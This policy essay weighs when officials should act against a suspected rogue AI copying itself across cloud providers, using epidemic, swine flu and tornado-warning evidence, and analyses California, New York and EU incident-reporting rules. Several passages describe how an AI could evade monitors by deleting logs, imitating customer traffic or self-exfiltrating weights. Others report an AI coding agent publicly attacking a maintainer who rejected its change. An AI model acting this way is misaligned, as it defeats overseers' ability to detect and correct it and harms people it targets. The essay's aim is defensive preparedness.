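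In a Johns Hopkins review of that preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, the reviewers objected that it grouped all the measures together, so nobody could tell which ones mattered. They also thought the results applied mainly to densely populated cities. The simulation might exaggerate the benefit of closing rural areas early.

*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* compared the trend in Italy's cases before and after the lockdown and estimated that acting a week earlier would have avoided 12,800 deaths, or 44%. The narrow range, from 38% to 50%, reflects only the statistical uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that something other than the lockdown changed the trend.

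*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared real regions and found a weaker relationship. When the analysis treated the date of the order as a continuous variable, it made a difference of only about a day in how long cases and deaths took to peak. Regions that acted especially late, however, took much longer to peak. The time to a peak is also a poor measure of lives saved, since a region can peak early with few deaths or with many.

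The estimates became politically important in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on how the UK's governments had handled the pandemic. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concluded that lockdown should have come a week earlier and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July. It also suggested that milder restrictions, if ministers had introduced them soon enough, might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

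Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the inquiry was treating speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the precision. Even if Knock and colleagues' model is right, their range runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Knock and colleagues also warned that unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures too, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, so some of the 23,000 might have died later in the year.

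A week's delay probably led to many thousands of deaths in England, though the exact number is uncertain, as is the share that a legal order could have prevented. The studies estimate D, the damage that delay adds when the threat is real. They do not help estimate p, because everyone now knows that the pandemic was severe. A similar study of a mild disease would find that waiting a week did very little harm, but few people would think of doing one.

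Delay may also make the response longer or more expensive. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, a lockdown that began a week earlier needed to last 35 days instead of 69 to bring new cases down to the same level. The calculation for the three clouds assumed that cutting off the agents would cost $2bn whenever officials did it. If a three-day wait doubled that cost to $4bn, the threshold for acting now would fall from 67% to 40%.

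### When waiting is right

In an epidemic, it is sometimes better to wait before acting. In *Control fast or control smart*, Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018) simulated a disease spreading among 1,000 farms. Officials could vaccinate the animals on as many farms as they liked, but only once, and vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it to the disease. On average, the total cost was lowest when they waited 40 days.

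Waiting helped partly because many outbreaks died out by themselves. But even among outbreaks that lasted more than 50 days, waiting 28 days was best. By then officials had a better idea of how fast the disease was spreading, so they could vaccinate closer to the right number of farms.

Conditions favoured waiting because the response was expensive, officials could not repeat it, and the outbreak doubled only about every two weeks in its early stages. Thompson and colleagues expect immediate action to be best when uncertainty shrinks slowly compared with the growth of the outbreak. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* makes the same point about early COVID-19, which grew so quickly that there was "effectively no time to learn" before governments had to decide.

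The decision about the three clouds can also change if the damage grows slowly or is capped. If the damage doubled every 30 days instead of every three, waiting 15 days would add only about $0.4bn, and officials should wait unless they were more than 83% sure. If the agents could never do more than $3bn of damage, perhaps because they had access to only a few isolated servers, the same wait would add at most $2bn, and the threshold for acting would be 50%.

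Officials should be careful about assuming that growth has a limit. Early growth often looks the same whether or not it will soon level off, and a network that seems isolated may have a connection nobody knew about.

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if that evidence could change the decision. If officials would cut off the agents whatever the forensic report concluded, or if the report will probably be inconclusive, they gain nothing by waiting for it. Waiting for a scheduled meeting doesn't help either if no new evidence is expected by then.

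Officials should be more cautious about responses they cannot undo. Suppose the $2bn cost of cutting off the agents builds up at $100m a day over 20 days, and officials can restore the accounts as soon as they learn that the agents are harmless. If finding out takes three days, acting on a false alarm would cost only $300m, and the threshold for acting now would fall from 67% to 23%. If cutting off the accounts would permanently destroy customers' data, the full $2bn cost would be immediate and the threshold would stay at 67%.

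Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "real option" value, and it usually favours waiting before an irreversible investment. But if a rogue AI might spread beyond recovery during the next three days, officials who wait risk permanently losing the option to contain it. A temporary disconnection could then be the more cautious choice, since it preserves the customers' data and the chance to stop the agents.

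Thompson and colleagues also tested a way to decide when to act during an outbreak. At each decision point, a computer estimates the average cost of acting now and of acting at each later date, and officials act as soon as acting now has the lowest estimated cost. Across a million simulated outbreaks, this method did better on average than fixed triggers, such as acting once eight farms had been infected, even when the researchers had set each trigger to its best possible number.

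A flexible rule like this has disadvantages for governments. It depends on a realistic model of how the threat spreads, and officials facing a rogue AI would have few past cases to build one from. A fixed trigger is also easier to rehearse and harder to dispute during an emergency. The flexible method minimised the average cost, but its expensive outbreaks tended to cost more than those under the fixed triggers. A government that cared most about avoiding a catastrophe would have to give extra weight to the worst cases, and would then act sooner.

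### When the adversary hides

Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might detect that investigators were looking for it. It could then delete logs, imitate an ordinary customer's traffic or stop copying itself while they were watching. Officials would have to decide how much a lack of evidence should reassure them.

How much a day without an alarm should reassure officials depends on how likely they would be to see nothing if a rogue AI were present. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of one, and their monitor never raises false alarms and has an 80% chance each day of catching an AI that isn't hiding. If the AI wouldn't hide, each day without an alarm multiplies the odds that it is present by 0.2, and after three such days the probability is below 0.1%. If the AI would hide well enough to reduce the monitor's daily chance of catching it to 10%, each day without an alarm multiplies the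 odds by 0.9, and after ten such days the probability is still almost 4%.

Even that is probably too reassuring, because one day's silence is not independent of the next. An AI that has found a way around the monitor on Monday can use it again on Tuesday. If there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI could evade the monitor completely, silence can at most halve the odds of a rogue AI, and the probability would stay above 5% however long officials waited. The negative Ebola tests in Bunia were falsely reassuring for the same reason.

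Hiding also makes the visible growth rate unreliable. Officials might see agents on the same three clouds for a week and conclude that the population is stable while new copies accumulate elsewhere. The damage might then arrive all at once instead of doubling every few days, and waiting would do much more harm than they had calculated.

Renting thousands of servers attracts attention, so an AI may have to spread slowly to stay hidden. This would give officials more time, and it is a reason not to assume the worst case, in which the AI grows rapidly with perfect stealth. It is unclear how severe this trade-off would be, because an AI that could earn money and rent servers through many small accounts might grow quickly without being noticed.

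Waiting passively for more evidence makes little sense against an adversary that controls how much evidence there is. Officials can instead look for signs that would be hard to suppress. For example, cloud providers could compare billing records with activity logs and look more closely at any server that someone is paying for but that appears idle. Missing logs are also mild evidence of a rogue AI, because logs are more likely to be missing if a rogue AI has deleted them.

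The providers could also ask the owners of all suspicious accounts to identify themselves by telephone or in person within a day. Most lawful customers could do this easily, but a rogue AI would have to find a person to help it or convincingly impersonate one. If an account's owner failed to respond, the account would become much more suspicious.

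## What does a false alarm cost?

Telephoning the owner of every suspicious account would also harm some innocent customers. One who missed the call because she was on a long flight might land to find her company's servers switched off. The calculations for the three clouds combine all such harm into one figure, $2bn, but a false alarm can do damage in three ways. The emergency measures cost money and sometimes kill people. People may take the next warning less seriously. And if whoever reported the problem suffers for it, others may keep quiet about problems they find.

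A government can usually add up the cost of its measures within a few years. The harm from lost trust and concealment is harder to measure because it occurs during a later emergency.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what the US government did next. Sencer was the director of the CDC at the time, and Millar helped to run the programme.

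Officials knew that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. They also had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for several months. On 13 March a memo to the health secretary argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed to offer the vaccine to the whole population.

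The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but no swine flu epidemic appeared. Some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December. Ford had not formally declared an emergency, but he had secured money and national coordination against the threat, so the case is a good guide to the harm a false alarm can do.

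Researchers took years to work out how many people the vaccine had harmed. The Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* reports that doctors found 1,098 patients who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had already received the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway, so researchers compared the rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In the original 1979 analysis, they estimated 8.8 extra cases per million people vaccinated, or about 400 in total.

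After a court ordered a reanalysis, researchers counted only adults with extensive paralysis or weakness and attributed between 211 and 246 cases to the vaccine. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* quotes a CDC figure of one extra case per 100,000 people, which implies about 450 cases. Thirty-two vaccinated patients died, though the vaccine may not have caused the illness in all of them.

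Congress had budgeted $137m for the programme. The government also accepted liability for every case of the syndrome that began within ten weeks of vaccination, and paid more than $90m in claims. The moratorium that stopped the programme also covered vaccine against the influenza strain that was actually circulating, so people at high risk could not get it again until February.

Sencer and Millar still defend the decision to put protection first, although they accept that it deserves "serious question and debate". They have a stake in the question, since a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977. But they are right that the money was a small price for insurance against a pandemic. The total was about $230m even with the claims, and a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have cost far more.

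The decision to give people the vaccine before the virus had spread is harder to defend. One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but stockpile it. Sencer and his colleagues feared that the virus would then spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it. Their objection was serious, because even a fast programme reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks.

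But by October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, which was good evidence that the danger had receded. An independent review that Califano commissioned criticised officials for deciding more in March than they needed to, and for not planning when to reconsider.

### Drastic measures against a rogue AI

Some proposed measures against a rogue AI would be much harder to stop or undo than the 1976 vaccinations, which officials could halt as soon as they had doubts. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assesses three that the United States might attempt by itself if such a system had spread around the world: setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools that would spread from computer to computer to take computing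 resources from the rogue system or delete it.

Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assumes that officials have established that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, so he does not estimate the cost of a false alarm. But most of the collateral damage he describes would occur whether or not the threat was real.

Setting off an electromagnetic pulse would be the worst response to a false alarm. It could cripple electricity supplies and communications over huge areas, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Nobody could undo this harm if the suspicious agents turned out to belong to a careless customer.

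An internet shutdown might be temporary, but Vermeer expects it to cause massive economic harm and endanger people who depend on connected services, including public safety and essential infrastructure controls. It would also cut off the people trying to coordinate a response. The AI tools could be more precise, but they are still speculative and could escape control. Releasing one over a false alarm might cause the kind of emergency officials were trying to prevent.

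All three measures might also fail against a real rogue AI, so officials should be surer that the threat is real before using them. Suppose an internet shutdown would cost a fifth as much as the damage it was meant to prevent, and had a one in four chance of preventing it. Under the decision rule for acting once and for all, officials would have to be at least 80% sure that the threat was real. If the shutdown had less than a one in five chance of working, it would not be worth attempting even if officials were certain that the threat was real.

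These proportions are only illustrative, because Vermeer gives no probabilities or total costs. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be a reliable solution, and that governments should focus mainly on preventing such a crisis and planning together beforehand.

Vermeer did not assess local measures, but he thinks cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better when officials know where the AI is running. A false alarm would then affect far fewer people. AI companies are also building emergency brakes for their own systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), although researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If such a brake stopped only one company's models, using it by mistake would be expensive for that company and its customers but would leave hospitals and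 power stations running.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The best evidence on how false alarms affect trust comes from US tornado warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. In *The societal impact of the tornado warning process*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) pointed out that there was little evidence for the common belief that false alarms make the public complacent.

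The two economists used a statistical model of tornado deaths and injuries across the country between 1986 and the mid-2000s to test whether similar tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. The published version, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, reports a large effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

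Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, the outcome that matters most, but not whether people ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms might differ in other ways that their model did not include. Poor radar coverage, for example, could lead forecasters to issue both more false alarms and less precise warnings of real tornadoes.

Surveys of how people respond to false alarms have produced conflicting results. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Another survey, which compared people's answers with the records for their counties, found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves but did not think false alarms were more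 common.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, neither their county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. On average, respondents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice.

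The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A person can tell an interviewer that she always takes shelter and still stay in bed when a siren sounds at 3 a.m., and only casualty data would reflect this. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a warning is followed by a violent storm but no tornado, or a tornado strikes the next town, the forecaster may record a false alarm while residents feel the warning was justified. In such cases, the official false-alarm ratio is a poor measure of residents' experience.

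Frequent false alarms probably make some people less careful, but they don't make most people ignore warnings. How far this applies to a rogue AI emergency is uncertain. Americans regularly see news of tornado deaths, which reminds them why tornado warnings exist. If the first declared AI emergency were a false alarm, people would not yet have seen a confirmed one. However, the people who would have to act first are cloud engineers and officials, who could examine the evidence themselves.

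The swine flu programme is more like an AI emergency in that it was a rare national alarm. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that it "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". But the backlash cannot have been decisive for long, because the share of Americans over 65 who had an annual flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to about two-thirds a decade later. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, helped by starting to pay for the vaccination.

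No one can separate the effect of the false alarm in 1976 from the effect of the injuries. The dispute over H1N1 in 2009 is similarly hard to interpret because many critics also suspected the WHO's advisers of serving drug companies.

### What happened to the countries that reported Omicron

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO named Omicron the next day. Botswana had found it too. Within hours of the South African announcement, Britain said it would stop flights from six southern African countries. The United States then barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region, including some that had reported no cases.

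Omicron soon caused an enormous wave of infections around the world, so the scientists' warning was not a false alarm, but their countries suffered anyway. In an industry survey, South African tourism businesses reported losing almost a billion rand in bookings within about two days. Tulio de Oliveira, who led the team that identified the variant, warned that the loss of flights was also delaying chemicals his laboratories needed to track it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for its advanced science.

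The bans could at best have slowed Omicron. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Britain lifted its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, by which time the variant was spreading widely in both countries.

Governments punished South Africa for reporting Omicron, but there is no clear evidence that this led anyone to conceal a later outbreak. South African scientists promptly reported two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in the spring of 2022. But successful concealment would leave little evidence, so nobody knows how many officials elsewhere decided to wait for another test before telling the WHO.

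Governments had an incentive to conceal outbreaks before COVID-19. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) estimates that Peru lost about $770m after it reported cholera in 1991, and India about $1.7bn after it reported plague in 1994, much of it from lost trade and tourism. A health minister who knew those figures would have a strong reason to hope that a suspicious cluster of cases had another explanation.

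An AI developer could face a similar choice. If its monitoring team found an agent copying itself to outside servers, reporting it might lead to lawsuits or an order to shut down a profitable model. The developer might also believe, perhaps correctly, that it could solve the problem quietly within days. It would be more tempted to stay silent if the government responded to every report with its most severe measures.

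### Making false alarms less costly

Graded levels let officials respond to weak evidence with less disruptive measures and save more disruptive ones for stronger evidence. In 1976, the government could have manufactured the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to healthy people. In the cloud case, providers could isolate suspicious accounts and preserve the customers' data before anyone considered disconnecting a whole region.

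Graded alarms work only if officials are willing to lower the level as well as raise it. From 2002 the United States had a five-colour scale for terrorist threats, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that expire on a set date. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether graded alarms preserve trust better than a single alarm.

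The evidence is stronger for stating the probability of a threat. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to the forecasts, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. In an economic model of tornado warnings, giving probabilities almost doubled the warnings' net benefit, because people took precautions that better matched the risk. A warning of a 20% chance is also easier to defend if nothing happens.

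In 1976 the advisory committee concluded only that a pandemic was possible, which a reader could have taken to mean odds of 2% or 50%. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past storms, but an official who announced a 20% chance that an AI was out of control would be giving a personal judgement, and should make that clear.

When officials stand down, they need to explain why the original decision was reasonable and how serious the danger was. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) suggests that the wording matters. In its experiments, people who learned that an earlier storm had left them unharmed tended to become less cautious, unless the description reminded them how easily it could have done damage. Most of the choices were hypothetical, so the effect may differ in a real emergency.

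The US government announced the end of the swine flu vaccinations in a press release. Sencer and Millar think regular briefings by scientists would have worked better, and that Ford's personal involvement had made the programme look political. This is plausible, but it is the untested judgement of two participants.

Protection from punishment may be the most effective help for people who report problems. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year of incidents that had put safety at risk. After a new law made these reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from penalties, the number rose to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is strong evidence that fear had kept controllers quiet, although the law also made reporting compulsory. A company with billions of dollars at stake might respond less readily to such protection than an individual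 controller.

Compensation could help too, but it must not reward carelessness. When Britain culls poultry to stop avian influenza, the government pays farmers for healthy birds but not for sick or dead ones, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money. A similar scheme for AI could cover the losses of cloud providers and lawful customers while leaving a negligent developer to pay for its own mistakes. Researchers have little reliable data on how far compensation increases reporting, because they rarely know how many cases people have hidden.

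A government would do best to settle the terms of compensation before an emergency. In January 1976, before the outbreak at Fort Dix, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. A member of the Surgeon General's staff returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year the manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims against them, and Sencer and Millar believe this convinced many people that the vaccine was unsafe.

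## Do today's AI incident rules raise the alarm in time?

A developer that finds one of its agents copying itself to outside servers may now have to tell the government. California has required developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents since January 2026. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. But most of the triggers in these rules require confirmed harm. Under Californian law, a developer could lose control of an AI system and have no duty to report it until somebody was hurt.

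### What California and New York require

The rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.
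2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not define "loss of control", so a company would have to choose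 among competing definitions.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so it can miss a danger that has not yet caused harm. Suppose an AI system had escaped its developer's control and was interfering with a hospital's ventilators, but had not yet injured anyone. This would not yet be the third kind of incident, which requires an injury. Neither deadline would apply unless the system had also deceived its developer.

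Deception is therefore the only one of the four triggers that a model can meet before it does any harm, but its threshold is high. A model that switched off a log to finish a task faster would have deceived its developer, but the company could argue that the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

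New York also requires less evidence before its deadline starts running. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that was still investigating could argue that it had not yet discovered one.

The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. California can fine a large frontier developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500m, up to $1m per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*, a guide for insurers and their clients, gives New York's limits as $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report in California, but the law's penalty for failing to report does not apply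 to them.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so an unnecessary report, like a confidential notification to the WHO, should do little damage to the company that files it. That would make a lower reporting threshold tolerable. Both states must also let members of the public report incidents, so a cloud provider or the victim of a break-in could report one that the developer had not.

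The Californian office must review the reports it receives from developers and may pass them to the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not give the office the power to stop a model or require it to pass on a report, however great the danger.

Large developers must also send both states summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A summary might warn officials about a dangerous model long before an incident, but it would be of little help with agents that had escaped a week before it arrived.

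### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, counts an incident as serious if it causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These thresholds are lower than California's, since serious property damage counts even if it costs far less than $1bn. The duty also covers tests, because under the European Commission's *Recital 115* it applies when either the development or the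 use of a model causes a serious incident.

The phrase "without undue delay" leaves a company to work out its own deadline. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) replaces it with fixed periods. Signing the Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code's drafters expected the obligations for systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

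The table compares the Code's triggers with those of the two states.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or removing them | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Loss of control of a model | Same | Yes: death or bodily injury |
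| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A catastrophic risk materialises | Same | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Deception to subvert the developer's controls | Same | No, but catastrophic risk must have increased |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No, on the most natural reading |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Yes |
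| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes, though a breach of rights may be enough by itself |

The five-day trigger is the most useful one in a rogue AI case. It covers cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which the Code defines as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing the weights or moving them out of secure storage. An AI system that copied its own weights to a rented server would meet this definition before it had damaged anything.

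A developer could still argue that it didn't have to report a model that had only copied itself. The Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. On this reading, copying alone would not be a serious incident, so the five-day deadline would never begin. That would make the Code's mention of self-exfiltration almost pointless, so the drafters probably didn't intend it. But the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't settle the question, because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models.

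The Code's evidence standard is fairly loose. A signatory must report if it establishes that its model contributed to the incident or suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The reporting period starts when it becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident began.

The first report can be incomplete and doesn't need a root cause analysis. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, and the company notes what it doesn't yet know. The company must also include any actions it recommends to the authorities, so it could use the report to ask for help with containment. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to submit a final report.

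The Code also makes some effort to reduce companies' fear of reporting. One recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also asks companies to keep records beforehand, because information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice the incident. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

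The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It asks a company to mention them only when they seem connected to a serious incident the company is already reporting. If agents escaped from a test and an engineer happened to switch them off in time, the AI Office might never hear about it.

### A test of escalation rules on ten incidents

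In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules like these catch the incidents they should. They drew on rules for public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to design their own procedure, applied it to ten incidents, and compared its design with those of SB 53 and the AI Act.

Their procedure is a flow chart with eight criteria:

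1. Causation: was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude incidents of this kind, such as military ones?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
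5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident can have three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

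The third criterion contains the pre-harm triggers, which lead straight to escalation. Like the WHO's list of diseases that states must always report, it relies on a judgement experts made beforehand. Gomez and colleagues think a pre-harm trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but can't see what the thief does with it.

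They began with 27 possible criteria and rejected many. They left out the attacker's intent because officials can rarely determine it early, which avoids one weakness of CISA's scoring system. They also decided that how fast an incident spreads affects its urgency but should not by itself determine whether to escalate. That choice is questionable for an AI system that copies itself, because its growth rate largely determines how long officials can safely wait.

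Five of the ten incidents led to escalation. One was the hacking campaign in which Chinese-linked attackers used Anthropic's Claude. Two were Russian influence operations. The others were sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of real people without their consent, and psychological harm among heavy chatbot users.

Three incidents were discarded. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another involved military targeting systems, which were out of scope. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before he carried out a school shooting. The AI might have helped detect that attack but had not caused it.

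The remaining two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. In the other, the test's example of loss of control, the maintainer of a shared piece of code rejected a change that an AI coding agent had proposed. The agent then researched him and attacked him publicly, apparently without being told to.

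This case probably produced only an alert because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. A developer's loss of control is one of the three grounds for immediate escalation, but somebody might have instructed the agent to retaliate against critics, in which case it was under a person's control the whole time. The harm was also limited, so there was no other obvious reason to escalate.

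A pre-harm trigger can therefore still require strong evidence in practice. Officials do not have to prove that anyone was hurt, but they do have to show that control has been lost. In the first hours of a rogue AI emergency, loss of control may be harder to prove than harm, because an agent whose owner is hiding looks much like an agent with no owner.

The test has some weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm both led to escalation because of the combined severity of many small harms, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Reconciling these results takes a good deal of judgement about how to add small harms together, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently.

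All ten cases were also notable enough for someone to document. The test can suggest which kinds of incident a rule might miss, but it can't show how many false alarms the rule would cause among the thousands of minor faults that developers deal with each year. Edelstein and colleagues' test of the WHO's questions was more informative about false alarms, because most of their 175 events turned out not to matter internationally.

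### Why current rules may miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that they expect to cause under-detection:

- Some triggers require confirmed harm even when the danger is clear earlier, as with stolen weights.
- Officials assess incidents one at a time, so they may overlook many small harms with a common cause. Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at its peak, and any one of them might have rated only 2 or 3 for severity.
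- Some legal thresholds are hard to test. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.
- The rules look for separate events with a beginning and an end, although some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The second problem would affect officials in the case of unexplained agents on three clouds, because each provider might see only a few odd accounts. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to combine computer failures with the same root cause, and set measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than 24 hours. The AI Code lets a company put several similar incidents in one report, but only if each is already serious enough to report on its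 own.

For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a normal rate and escalating when harms rise unusually far above it, much as banks do with fraud losses. This could also help with a gradual loss of control, which has no obvious starting date. A regulator might track how often agents exceed their permissions and investigate if the rate doubled within a month. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as exceeding permissions and share data that most keep private.

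The developers who see the most have the least incentive to report it, and Gomez and colleagues consider this a strong argument for compulsory reporting. It is also a reason to use simple triggers, because a company that has to decide whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" has a large financial interest in the answer.

SB 53 supports the study's main point, but the gap in its reporting rules is wider than the study suggests. According to the study, the theft of weights must result in "death, bodily injury, or property damage" to count as a critical safety incident. That wording closely matches a definition in section 1107(c)(1) of the Labor Code, which helps determine which employees the law protects as whistleblowers. The duty to report depends on a narrower definition in section 22757.11(d)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, which mentions only death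 and bodily injury. If thieves used stolen weights to do $500m of damage without hurting anyone, SB 53's rules on stolen weights would not require a report.

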